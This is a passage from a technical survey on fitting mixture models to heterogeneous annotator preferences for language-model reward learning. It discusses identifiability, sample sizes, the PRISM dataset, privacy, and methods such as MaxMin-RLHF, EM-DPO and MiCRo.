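The choice formula also assumes that adding a third response never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. Fang and colleagues note that critics find this too restrictive and cite the red bus–blue bus problem, in which two options are practically the same. Responses sampled from one language model are often near-copies of each other. Suppose that every annotator is indifferent between response 1 and response 2, and that response 3 is a near-copy of response 2. If 55% of annotators first choose between the two kinds of answer, response 1 gets half of their votes and responses 2 and 3 share the rest. If the other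 annotators choose at random among all three, the overall shares are 0.425, 0.287 and 0.287, and every pair is still split evenly. The data then match the example with opposed types, although no annotator prefers any of the responses. Chidambaram and colleagues' experiment on three-way choices, which a later section covers, generates choices from the standard formula and so can't test this assumption. Linked comparisons can help distinguish indifference from opposed preferences, since indifferent annotators repeat their choices only half the time.

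### Prompts that appear only once

The result for five responses treats each response's score as a free parameter. This approach can't work if a dataset contains one pair per prompt, because every new prompt adds one observed rate and $K$ unknown reward gaps. Annotator identities don't help if each prompt goes to only one person. Any assignment of annotators to types would then fit the data perfectly, because each type's gaps could be chosen to agree with its members' votes.

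Recovery then depends on features that the prompts share. With $d$ features, a linear mixture has $Kd+K-1$ unknowns regardless of the number of prompts. For two types and 50 features, that is 101 unknowns. A shared reward function also lets a model predict preferences for new prompts, as Fang and colleagues point out. But the model can only recover differences between types that the features capture. If annotators disagree about humour and no feature measures it, their disagreement will look like random choice or be attributed to a feature that happens to vary with humour.

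For a neural reward model, the shared structure is whatever the network generalises from one prompt to another, and no identifiability theorem described here covers it. A developer can rely less on that generalisation by giving a small set of prompts to many annotators. Disagreements on those prompts are direct evidence of types and can show whether the types the network finds elsewhere are real.

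### Careless annotators who look like a type

A type in the mixture model is any group with its own reward function, and two types can differ without having different tastes. An annotator who clicks at random behaves like someone whose reward gaps are all zero. One who shares the majority's preferences but pays less attention behaves like someone with the majority's reward gaps multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Given enough data, EM will separate both from the careful majority as hidden types.

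Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model this variation in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They assume that all annotators share one reward function and that an annotator chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(s\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and the scale $s$ measures how consistently the annotator follows it. The scale depends on information about the annotator, such as demographic data. An annotator with a scale of zero chooses at random, and one with a negative scale tends to choose the worse response.

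Doubling every scale and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scale and reward can't be learned together without a restriction. Liu and colleagues fix part of the scale function in advance. They describe annotators with a zero or negative scale as non-expert or even adversarial. A mixture model would describe annotators with a scale of −1 as a type with opposite preferences. The two descriptions give the same probability for every choice, so no number of comparisons can show whether these people made mistakes or disagreed.

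The confusion is worse with anonymous data. The 70/30 split between opposed types produced the same data as a population in which 60% choose at random. A developer who assumes that the annotators are careless would conclude that most of the data is noise and miss the 30% who hold a consistent minority view. Knowing which annotator made each choice makes it possible to distinguish these two populations. If both opposed types choose their preferred response with probability 0.9, annotators repeat their choices 82% of the time, compared with 63% in the population where some choose at random.

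Careless annotators can also distort a real minority type. Suppose that 60% of annotators choose A with probability 0.9, 15% choose it with probability 0.1, and 25% click at random. Each makes many comparisons of the same kind, and the developer fits two types. The best fit combines the random clickers and the minority into a second type, with 40% of annotators and a 0.35 probability of choosing A. The minority then looks almost three times as large as it is, and its estimated reward gap is −0.62 instead of −2.20. Fitting a third type would separate the minority from the random clickers.

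A developer can look for differences in consistency by plotting one type's reward gaps against another's over many pairs. If the points lie near a straight line through zero with a positive slope, the types probably differ in consistency rather than taste. A slope near zero means one type chooses almost at random, and a negative slope means the types are opposed. The plot can't separate carelessness from sincere indifference, or error from disagreement, so the developer needs other evidence for that, such as questions with an obvious correct answer. People with unusual tastes should get these right. Those who click at random will get about half wrong, and those who have misread the instructions and choose the worse response will get most wrong.

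## How many comparisons are needed, and from whom

Types that unlimited data would identify may not show up in a dataset of realistic size, and the total number of comparisons is a poor guide to whether they will. Ten thousand comparisons from ten thousand people reveal very little about each person's type, while the same number from ten people would identify each person's type almost perfectly but couldn't show how common the types are. Fitting the mixture requires enough comparisons per annotator to identify each person's type, enough annotators per type to estimate the mixing weights, and enough comparisons per type to learn the rewards.

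### Placing an annotator

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator with known rewards. On every pair, type 1 annotators choose the first response with probability 0.8, and type 2 annotators choose it with probability 0.2. An annotator's most likely type is the one whose preference matches most of their choices, so the fit assigns annotators to the wrong type when most of their choices go against their own type's preference. With three comparisons, this happens with probability $3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$.

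| Comparisons per annotator | Misplaced, 0.8 against 0.2 | Misplaced, 0.6 against 0.4 | Minority members misplaced, 0.8 against 0.2, minority share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% | 26.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.6% |

The table skips even numbers because, with equally common types, a second comparison either agrees with the first or produces a tie, so it doesn't reduce the error. When the types are as close as 0.6 and 0.4, reducing the error to 2% takes about 100 comparisons per annotator instead of nine.

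The last column shows that members of small groups are harder to identify. If only 10% of annotators belong to the minority type, one choice that fits the minority raises an annotator's probability of belonging to it to just 31%, so after one comparison the majority is still the most likely type for everyone. After nine comparisons, the overall error is 1.1%, but the error is 0.3% for the majority and 8.6% for the minority.

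The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. Let $p_{1n}$ and $p_{2n}$ be the two types' probabilities of choosing the first response in comparison $n$. For equally common types, a standard bound on the probability of misplacing an annotator is

$$\frac12\prod_n \rho_n,\qquad \rho_n=\sqrt{p_{1n}\,p_{2n}}+\sqrt{(1-p_{1n})(1-p_{2n})}.$$

A pair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has $\rho=0.8$, so each such comparison cuts the bound by a fifth. With 0.6 and 0.4, $\rho$ is 0.98. If the types agree, $\rho$ is 1 and the comparison contributes nothing, even if both strongly prefer the same item. When only a quarter of the pairs divide the types, an annotator must make about 36 comparisons to supply nine useful ones.

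A pair can help tell two types apart even when both favour the same response. If one type chooses the first response with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.75, $\rho$ is 0.956, and the pair supplies roughly twice as much evidence as a pair where those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

### Estimating shares and rewards

If every annotator's type were known, the standard error of a mixing weight $\alpha$ estimated from $M$ annotators would be $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/M}$. For a 10% minority and 1,000 annotators, that is just under one percentage point. If types are hidden and each annotator makes a single comparison, in which one type picks a given option with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, the error rises to 2.3 points even when those probabilities are known. Matching the original precision would then take about six times as many annotators. More comparisons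 per person can bring the error back down to about one point but no lower, because the remaining error comes from which annotators happen to be sampled. With ten annotators, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no one from the minority, in which case no number of comparisons from those annotators would reveal it.

How accurately a type's reward can be learned depends on the total number of comparisons its members make. For a linear reward with $d$ features, known types and no penalty, the classical large-sample approximation is that the prediction loss exceeds the best possible by about $d/(2N_k)$, where $N_k$ is the number of comparisons from type $k$. Keeping this excess to 0.01 takes 50 comparisons per feature, or 2,500 for 50 features. If the type makes only 10% of the comparisons, the whole dataset must be ten times that size.

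In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions for several language models, from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. Under the same rule, each type would need 38,400 comparisons for the smallest GPT-2 and 614,400 for GPT-3. A penalty or a smaller set of features reduces these numbers, possibly by a lot. But a developer who fits a separate, unpenalised reward to a small type using a full set of language-model features is very likely fitting noise.

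Putting annotators in the wrong cluster also makes the estimated rewards less accurate. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies an algorithm that sorts annotators into clusters and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to each. The paper bounds the relative error of a cluster's reward by the larger of two terms, up to a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the cluster's comparisons accumulate. The second is the number of annotators wrongly included in or left out of the cluster, divided by the cluster's size. Once the second term is larger, recruiting more annotators no longer helps if each still makes only the same small number of comparisons.

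In the 0.8-against-0.2 example, suppose a developer sorts annotators by three comparisons and fits the rewards to different comparisons by the same people. Type 1's cluster then chooses the first response with probability $0.896\times0.8+0.104\times0.2=0.738$, which gives a reward gap of 1.03 instead of 1.39. Sorting by nine comparisons raises the gap to 1.31. Wu and colleagues likewise use separate samples to sort and to fit. This avoids the exaggerated gaps that hard EM produces when it sorts and fits with the same choices, but it leaves gaps that are too small. Soft assignment accounts for uncertainty about each person's type, so it has neither bias when the model is correct and the data are plentiful.

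### What the theorems guarantee

The published sample-size results address the harder problem in which the types are unknown in advance. Two assume a fixed set of $m$ items, such as $m$ responses to one prompt, with no features linking them.

Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, estimate each type's choice probabilities by tensor decomposition and then convert them into rewards. Each annotator judges a random few of a preselected list of pairs, which must connect all the responses to one another. The types must have similar shares and sufficiently different choice probabilities, with the differences spread over many pairs instead of concentrated in a few. For $K$ types, the method then needs a number of annotators of order

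$$K^{3.5}\,m^3(\log m)^4.$$

Doubling the number of types multiplies this by 11, and doubling the number of responses multiplies it by more than eight. The theorem also requires $K$ to be much smaller than $m^{2/7}$. This means $m$ must be well above 11 for two types and well above 280 for five, and few developers collect that many responses to a prompt.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm needs fewer comparisons because it first simplifies each annotator's data. Each annotator compares only a few of the $m(m-1)/2$ possible pairs of responses, so two annotators of the same type may have hardly any pairs in common. For each response, the algorithm subtracts the number of times the annotator rejected it from the number of times they chose it. These $m$ net-win counts preserve most of the difference between types and remove much of the noise. In simulations with 1,200 annotators and 1,200 items, ordinary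 $k$-means clustering of the raw choices never came close to recovering the types, but clustering the net-win counts did.

Their theorem assumes equally large types whose rewards are independent random draws, with gaps of at most 5. For $M$ annotators, it is enough to have about

$$K\max\{m,M\}\,\log m\,(\log M)^2$$

comparisons per type, up to a constant. If there are at least as many annotators as responses, each person must supply about $K^2$ comparisons times the logarithmic factors. Sorting people is the expensive part. Ignoring constants, it takes at least $K$ times as many comparisons as fitting the rewards to the same accuracy.

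The constant in the theorem's condition matters in practice. If the logarithms are natural, the condition for 1,200 annotators, 1,200 responses and two types requires about 365,000 comparisons from each person, roughly half of all possible pairs, and guarantees only that at most 14% of each type is misplaced. With 120 annotators and 120 responses, the condition can't be met if people judge each pair only once. Yet in simulations of that size, with about 357 comparisons per annotator, Wu and colleagues found that the estimated rewards were close to the true ones when the number of clusters was right. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how the requirement grows, but not for setting a data collection target. The theorem also assumes that the types' rewards are independent, whereas real types probably share most of their tastes, which makes them harder to tell apart.

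Li and colleagues use features, so their result covers comparisons on many different prompts. Their model has no annotators to place, so the question is how well the fitted mixture predicts choice probabilities. If preference vectors and feature differences are bounded, the mean squared error after $N$ comparisons is at most a constant times

$$\frac{(\log N)^{d+1}}{N}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the $1/N$ rate of a single logistic regression, even though the mixture can have any number of types. But the logarithm's exponent grows with the number of features. With a million comparisons and ignoring the constant, the expression is 0.036 for three features and 6.95 for five, although a squared error in a probability can never exceed 1. If preferences have heavier tails, so that only their variance is finite, the rate is slower. Ignoring logarithms, it is $N^{-2/27}$ for 50 features,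 so halving the bound takes more than 10,000 times as much data.

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual performance is better. The simulations by Li and colleagues used 18,000 training comparisons and three features. The expression is 0.51 for those values, but the measured errors were small enough to report in units of 0.0001.

### Why good predictions don't establish the types

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a fit has found the right types. Li and colleagues note that the best-fitting predictions for the observed pairs are unique, but more than one mixture may produce them. With limited data, mixtures that predict nearly the same choices are as much of a problem as those that predict exactly the same ones.

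The previous section described two populations that can't be distinguished with two answers per person. In the first, half the annotators choose A with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. In the second, 20% choose A with probability 0.9 and 80% with probability 0.4. If the first population is the true one, how many annotators are needed before the data are, on average, 20 times as likely under it as under the second?

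| Comparisons per annotator | Evidence per annotator (mean log-likelihood ratio) | Annotators needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no number is enough | – |
| 3 | 0.0049 | about 610 | about 1,830 |
| 9 | 0.150 | about 20 | about 180 |

Tripling the comparisons per annotator makes each person about 30 times as informative. This is a much larger gain than the theory of Oh and Shah suggests. In their two-type example, doubling the comparisons per annotator halves the number of annotators the theorem requires, so the total number of comparisons stays the same. The gain can't continue indefinitely, because once the types are clear, more comparisons from the same person mostly help to estimate the rewards. But three comparisons per person, the minimum for recovering general mixtures, provide only weak evidence about what the types are.

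### What real datasets contain

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so only the anonymous likelihood can be used. The most detailed public account of a dataset that does is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people around the world held live conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100.

| Feature | PRISM | Consequence for a mixture model |
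|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, each with a pseudonymous ID and a survey profile | Choices by the same person can go into one responsibility |
| Conversations | 8,011, or 5.3 per person | Few separate topics per person |
| Scored responses | 68,371, or 46 per person | At most about 45 comparisons per person |
| Opening turn | Up to four responses from different models | Responses vary, so tastes have room to show |
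| Later turns | Two responses from the model the person rated highest | Responses are more alike and depend on earlier choices |
| Prompts | Written by the participants | Little exact overlap between people |

Each person's forty-five comparisons provide less information than their number suggests, even though that number looks ample next to the placement table. Four scores yield six comparisons, which aren't independent, because someone who scores A above B and B above C has also scored A above C. A model that counts all six as separate evidence will be too confident about each person's type. Most of the other comparisons are between two answers from one model, and Kirk and colleagues found that the scores of such answers differed less. The later turns also violate the condition that preferences be independent of the features, since participants see more of whatever they liked at the start.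 Restricting the analysis to the opening turns would be cleaner but would leave about five occasions per person.

PRISM also provides evidence that people's prompts depend on who they are, though only modestly. Such dependence would undermine the usual formula for responsibilities. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and regressed each topic on participants' characteristics. After controlling for whether participants were told to choose a controversial subject, a value-laden one or any subject they liked, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, women and non-binary participants discussed gender more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

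Among US participants, even the most widely chosen model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random, compared with 25% by pure chance. This disagreement reflects differences in taste, but also differences in prompts, uneven answers from the same model and careless scoring, so it isn't a measure of hidden types. People still differed in what they preferred when their prompts had the same meaning, which is more direct evidence of differences in taste. In one cluster of such prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. Fourteen people are far too few to estimate a mixture, but a developer would want more prompts that overlap in this way.

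*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates with experiments that existing ways of collecting comparisons are insufficient for learning certain preferences, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset to address this. In a mixture, if all the candidate responses treat a subject in the same way, every $\rho_n$ is 1 on that subject, and neither more annotators nor a better algorithm will reveal who would have liked something else. *PRISM-X* (2026), which used PRISM to study personalised fine-tuning, observed that few datasets have the features needed to learn personal preferences.

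### A collection plan

The calculations and PRISM's limitations suggest giving each annotator a random tag that stays the same across all their comparisons. If that is impossible, three-way choices are the main alternative. They also suggest having each annotator make a few dozen comparisons, some on a small shared set of pairs and the rest on a wider pool.

The shared set is necessary because random overlap is small. Two people who each judge 40 prompts drawn at random from a pool of 20,000 have on average $40^2/20{,}000=0.08$ prompts in common. Giving everyone the same ten pairs guarantees that any two people have at least ten in common.

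Those shared pairs should divide opinion, but an even vote doesn't show that they do, since indifferent annotators also split evenly. A developer can run a pilot study and look for pairs whose answers correlate with each other. If two equally common types of annotator choose the first response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 on both of two pairs, the answers to those pairs have a correlation of 0.36 across annotators, which is easy to detect with 100 people. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.04, and detecting it from just two pairs would take around 2,500 people. A pilot will therefore find strong divisions and miss subtle ones. The wider pool should still resemble ordinary use, because a reward learned only from controversial prompts may be poor on other prompts, and because pairs selected for disagreement don't reflect how much annotators disagree in general.

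Software should assign both prompts and responses at random, so that the E-step's assumption about prompts holds by design. This makes the comparisons somewhat less realistic, since people may judge answers to their own questions more carefully.

Developers need to recruit deliberately to get enough comparisons from a small type. Suppose a minority type includes half of some identifiable group that makes up 10% of the population, and 5% of everyone else, or 9.5% of people overall. To get 2,500 comparisons from this type at 40 per person, a developer who samples the population at random needs about 660 annotators. Drawing half the sample from the group and half from everyone else reduces this to about 230. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. At that rate, and if 40 comparisons took as long, total pay would fall from about £6,900 to £2,400.

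The raw mixing weight would then be far too high, at 27.5%. The developer should estimate a separate weight for each recruitment group and combine them by population share, $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.05=0.095$. Even if every annotator's type were known, the standard error of this estimate would be 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the larger random sample. Sampling a minority more heavily therefore improves the estimate of its reward but makes the estimate of its share less certain. It also requires knowing which groups contain more of the minority type. Hidden types may not follow demographic lines, and where they don't, the developer can instead screen many people with the shared pairs and invite those who give minority-type answers to compare more pairs.

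### The privacy cost of linking

A random tag contains no personal information, but a few dozen of an annotator's judgements about religion, abortion or immigration may reveal their convictions. A mixture model makes that inference explicit by computing the probability that the person belongs to a type. Demographic profiles increase the risk of identification. PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, so country of birth, two genders and six age bands would give 900 possible combinations. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, checked for personal details and prohibited users of the data from identifying participants, but they acknowledge that risks remain because the conversations are sensitive.

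A developer can publish the tags without the profiles, or keep both in-house and release only the fitted rewards. Another option is to give each person a new tag after every few comparisons. Each history then reveals less about the person, but it also provides less evidence for fitting the mixture. In the example with two populations, replacing one tag for nine comparisons with three tags for three comparisons each reduces the evidence from each annotator from 0.150 to 0.015, so the study would need ten times as many people.

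## Mixtures inside language-model reward models

Much of the theory so far treats a type's reward as a list of weights on known features. In practice, the reward comes from a language model with billions of parameters, and a developer has to decide how much of it the types should share. Sharing saves memory and lets a small type benefit from everyone else's data, but it also limits how much the types' judgements can differ.

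### Four designs

The simplest design gives each type its own complete reward model. These models share only their starting point, and each additional type takes as much memory as the first.

A design with far fewer parameters keeps one language model, the backbone, and adds a small output head for each type. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and each head computes its own weighted sum of them. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) freeze a reward model with three billion parameters and train 20 heads on it. If the backbone outputs 3,072 numbers, as Llama 3.2 3B does, the 20 heads have 61,440 parameters in total, about 0.002% of the backbone's count.

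With a frozen backbone, the model is the linear mixture of the earlier sections, so the same sample-size arithmetic applies. The 36,000 training comparisons come to 1,800 per head, which is fewer than the number of features. At 50 comparisons per feature, each head would need more than 150,000. The heads therefore depend heavily on short training, penalties, and the backbone already having useful features. If the backbone learned from pooled preferences, it may also have discarded some of the information that distinguishes annotators.

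A third design makes the mixing weights depend on the prompt. A second small network, the router, takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each head. This design is called a mixture of experts, and each head is an expert. The router can weight the experts differently for a question about tax law than for a request for a poem.

The fourth design trains a policy for each type and uses DPO's formula to calculate the reward from that policy. The developer gets several language models that can answer prompts without a separate reinforcement-learning stage, but has to train and store all of them. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with Mistral 7B and note that memory grows in proportion to the number of types and computation grows at least as fast. A DPO run took them about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. If each policy update takes one such run, training four policies for five EM iterations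 takes about five hours.

| Design | Each extra type adds | All types share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | a whole language model | only the starting point |
| One network with several heads | a few thousand parameters | the backbone |
| Heads with a router | a few thousand parameters | the backbone and the router |
| A policy for each type | a whole language model | the reference model |

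### Sixty simulated users

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses separate reward models and hard assignment. Each iteration assigns every person to the reward model that gives their choices the highest probability, ignoring mixing weights, and then refits each model to data from the people assigned to it.

For the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following written instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues prepared three pairs of groups. In the first pair, one group wanted answers a primary-school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field could understand. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. In the third, one group wanted friendly, funny answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing, so each mixture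 had 60 training users. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had assigned all 60 to the correct groups.

This shows that the algorithm can work, but the test was easy. All 30 members of a group followed the same instruction, so they differed only in the prompts they saw and in GPT-4's randomness. The population was built from two types, and the algorithm was set to look for two. Suppose one group chooses the first response in a pair with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If the rewards are right, five comparisons per person would place all 60 people correctly 93% of the time. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same five comparisons would misplace about 19 of the 60. Simulated groups with opposite instructions can't show whether real annotators fall into types, or whether the method would find types that agree on most things.

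Equal groups also hide the error caused by leaving out the mixing weights. Suppose the majority outnumbers the minority ten to one, the majority chooses the first response with probability 0.8 and the minority with probability 0.2, and everyone makes three comparisons. Even with the correct rewards, the rule misplaces 10.4% of each group. Because the majority is larger, its misplaced members would make up 54% of the minority's cluster. On new comparisons, that cluster would choose the minority's favourite only 48% of the time.

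Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group sizes when they tested a single pooled reward on two groups, one that wanted simple answers and one that wanted expert-level answers. The last column of the table below averages the two groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
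| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the pooled reward predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip. Three-quarters of the drop in minority accuracy has already happened at 2:1. But accuracy across the whole population is as high at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy on a representative test set would miss this drop.

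The two groups probably agreed more often than their instructions suggest. If they had judged the same test pairs and disagreed on every one, their accuracies would add up to 1, because the pooled reward would be right about one group whenever it was wrong about the other. At a 1:1 ratio the accuracies add up to 1.37, so if the test pairs were the same, the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of them.

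### EM-DPO on opinion polls

EM-DPO (Chidambaram and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) uses soft assignment and one policy per type. Each policy trains with DPO on everyone's data, weighted by responsibility. The method also handles three-way choices by putting the rewards implied by each policy into the standard choice formula. The printed algorithm starts from identical policies, but Chidambaram and colleagues explain in their discussion of limitations that they initialise with groups from $k$-means clustering, which lets the types separate.

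One of their two datasets comes from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of poll results by country. They simulated 1,500 training users, of whom 15% were from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each user answered 32 questions, which produced 48,000 comparisons. For each question, the simulation drew the chosen answer from the poll results for the user's country and picked the rejected answer at random from the others.

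These users match the mixture model better than real people would. A simulated Mexican's answers to different questions are independent, so no Mexican user is consistently more religious or more left-wing than another. The Bradley-Terry model also holds exactly within each country if the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the answers the user didn't choose. For example, 84% of Mexicans support using the army against drug traffickers and 13% oppose it, so "support" beats "oppose" in 84 of every 97 comparisons between them. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of 84/13, or 1.87.

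One assumption fails when a question has more than two answers, because the pair a user sees then depends on the answer the simulation drew for that user. The pair is therefore evidence about the user's country, but the E-step leaves it out. The test questions are also rewordings of training questions, so the test measures how well the policies have learned a country's known opinions and gives little evidence about how they would do on new subjects.

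| Country | DPO with true country labels | EM-DPO | $k$-means, then DPO | One pooled DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.702 | 0.681 |
| Indonesia | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Mexico | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| Pakistan | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.754 |

EM-DPO is more accurate than the pooled policy for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its average accuracy over the four countries is 0.735, compared with 0.730 for the pooled policy. If each accuracy was measured on the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, its standard error is nearly three percentage points, and none of these differences is convincing.

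The evaluation also favours EM-DPO. For each country, it uses whichever policy has the highest average reward margin on that country's evaluation data, where the margin is the implied reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A deployed system would have to choose a policy without seeing that data. Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of policies. Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for EM-DPO, but their $k$-means baseline has two clusters and the pooled baseline has one policy.

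Their summary puts more weight on the margins, which are larger for EM-DPO than for any baseline in all four countries. EM-DPO even exceeds the policies that had the true country labels, with a margin of 1.62 against 1.18 for Pakistan. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found hidden structure within the countries. But the simulation draws every user from a given country in the same way, so there is no such structure to find. A likelier explanation is that EM-DPO's policies are more confident, since doubling every reward gap would double the margin without changing any predictions.

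### Opposed personalities and three-way choices

The second dataset tests the claim that three-way choices reveal types that comparisons can't. It uses 990 short phrases about behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy", each with a score of −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. A simulated personality has a weight for each trait, and its reward for a phrase is the phrase's score multiplied by the weight for that trait. Personality 1 has weights of 3 for openness, 2 for extraversion and −2.5 for neuroticism. Personality 2 has the opposite weights. Personality 3 has weights of 2 for both conscientiousness and agreeableness. The three personalities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of users. Each user makes a single choice, so the data are anonymous and the first two personalities cancel out in comparisons.

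| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with true labels | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, comparisons | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| $k$-means, three-way choices | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| $k$-means, comparisons | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| One pooled DPO policy | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |

Switching EM-DPO from pairwise comparisons to three-way choices raises accuracy by 6.9 points for personality 1 and 3.4 points for personality 2, as expected from the theory. It lowers accuracy by 1.7 points for personality 3, whose opposite is absent from the data.

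Some of the improvement would probably have occurred anyway, since choosing the best of three responses gives two comparisons instead of one. The $k$-means baseline provides a rough estimate of this effect. It gains only about 1.5 points for each of the opposed personalities, so EM-DPO's larger gain for personality 1 is reasonable evidence that the third response helps to separate the types.

Separation is still far from complete. For the opposed personalities, EM-DPO with three-way choices closes about a third of the gap between a coin flip and the accuracy of policies with true labels. Weighted by the personalities' shares, its accuracy is 0.60, against 0.58 for both EM-DPO with comparisons and the pooled policy. In Chidambaram and colleagues' table, the pooled policy is more accurate than three-way EM-DPO for personality 3, and three-way $k$-means has a larger margin for personality 1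 (0.246 against 0.152). These results are exceptions to their statement that three-way EM-DPO performs best on both margins and accuracy.

### Mixing weights that depend on the prompt

MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, trains reward heads and a router together on anonymous comparisons. Let $f_k(x)$ be the weight that the router gives to head $k$ for prompt $x$. The loss for a comparison is

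$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)\;+\;0.5\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\log f_k(x).$$

The first term is the usual mixture likelihood with prompt-dependent weights. The second rewards the router for spreading its weight evenly, and Shen and colleagues include it to stop one head from dominating.

At this strength, the second term can outweigh the first. The second term is zero when the router gives all its weight to one head, and −0.80 when it spreads the weight evenly over five. A coin flip has a prediction loss of 0.69, so spreading the weight evenly over five useless heads gives a total loss of −0.11. Picking one perfect head for every prompt gives a total loss of zero, which is worse. With more than four heads, the penalty therefore prevents single-head routing from minimising the total loss, however accurate the heads are.

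Two of the training sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, contain ratings of responses on several scales. For each scale, Shen and colleagues treated the higher-rated response as the chosen one, then removed pairs on which all the scales agreed. This left 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The same two responses can appear more than once with opposite labels, because one may be more helpful and the other more concise. The hidden types in this data are therefore rating scales, so a method that recovers them has not necessarily found groups of people.

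A second stage adapts the router to additional context, such as a user's instructions or history, while the heads stay fixed. For each new comparison it computes target weights

$$f_k \propto \omega_k\, p_k^{1/\tau},$$

where $\omega_k$ is the router's current weight for head $k$, $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gave to the user's choice, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The router then trains to reproduce these targets. Shen and colleagues derive the formula from the Hedge algorithm, a standard way of combining expert predictions. With $\tau=1$ it is the formula for an annotator's responsibilities after one comparison.

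Wang and colleagues recommend setting $\tau$ to 0.001, so the formula raises each probability to the power of 1,000. If two heads start with equal weights, and one gives the user's choice a probability of 0.61 while the other gives it 0.60, the first head's target weight is 15 million times the second's. In effect, this is hard assignment of each comparison to one head. A head that is slightly better on most comparisons and badly wrong on the rest can therefore end up with most of the weight.

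Shen and colleagues report that their heads capture diverse preferences and that the full method matches fully supervised methods. Wang and colleagues later examined what such heads learn.

### Do the experts mean anything?

Wang and colleagues compare three versions of the same mixture of experts. One has no penalty on the router, one uses MiCRo's penalty, and the third, which they call sparse, adds three penalties of its own. These push the router to use few experts for each prompt, to use all experts about equally over a batch of prompts, and to keep the experts' reward gaps uncorrelated.

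For a controlled test, they used questions and answers from 16 Reddit forums, sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. They trained five experts without using the categories. For each expert, they then took the 50 validation prompts on which the router gave it the most weight, and labelled the expert with the most common category among them. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that belong to that category.

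| Model | Accuracy | Average purity | Expert's advantage in its own category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward head | 70.7% | – | – |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with that label would have a purity of about 41% even if its top prompts were random. MiCRo's 50.3% isn't much better, because its router weights the experts almost equally. Its penalty should have this effect, but the weights are nearly equal without any penalty too. In the sparse version, the router gives most of the weight on a typical prompt to one expert, for an effective count of 1.3 experts.

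The pattern is similar for 20 experts trained on a sample of preference-700K, a large collection of public comparisons. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to describe the prompts on which each expert was most active. The descriptions for sparse experts included competitive mathematics problems and requests for summaries or for help with illegal or harmful activities. On the 10% of prompts where a sparse expert had the most weight, it was on average 15.1 points more accurate than the average expert. In the other two versions, the advantage was at most 0.1 points. Human raters also found the sparse experts' prompts the most coherent.

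The advantage measures how much the experts differ, not how good they are. An expert can have a large advantage because the others receive little training on its prompts and do badly on them. The sparse model's overall accuracy is 83.8%, slightly below the 84.8% of the version without a penalty.
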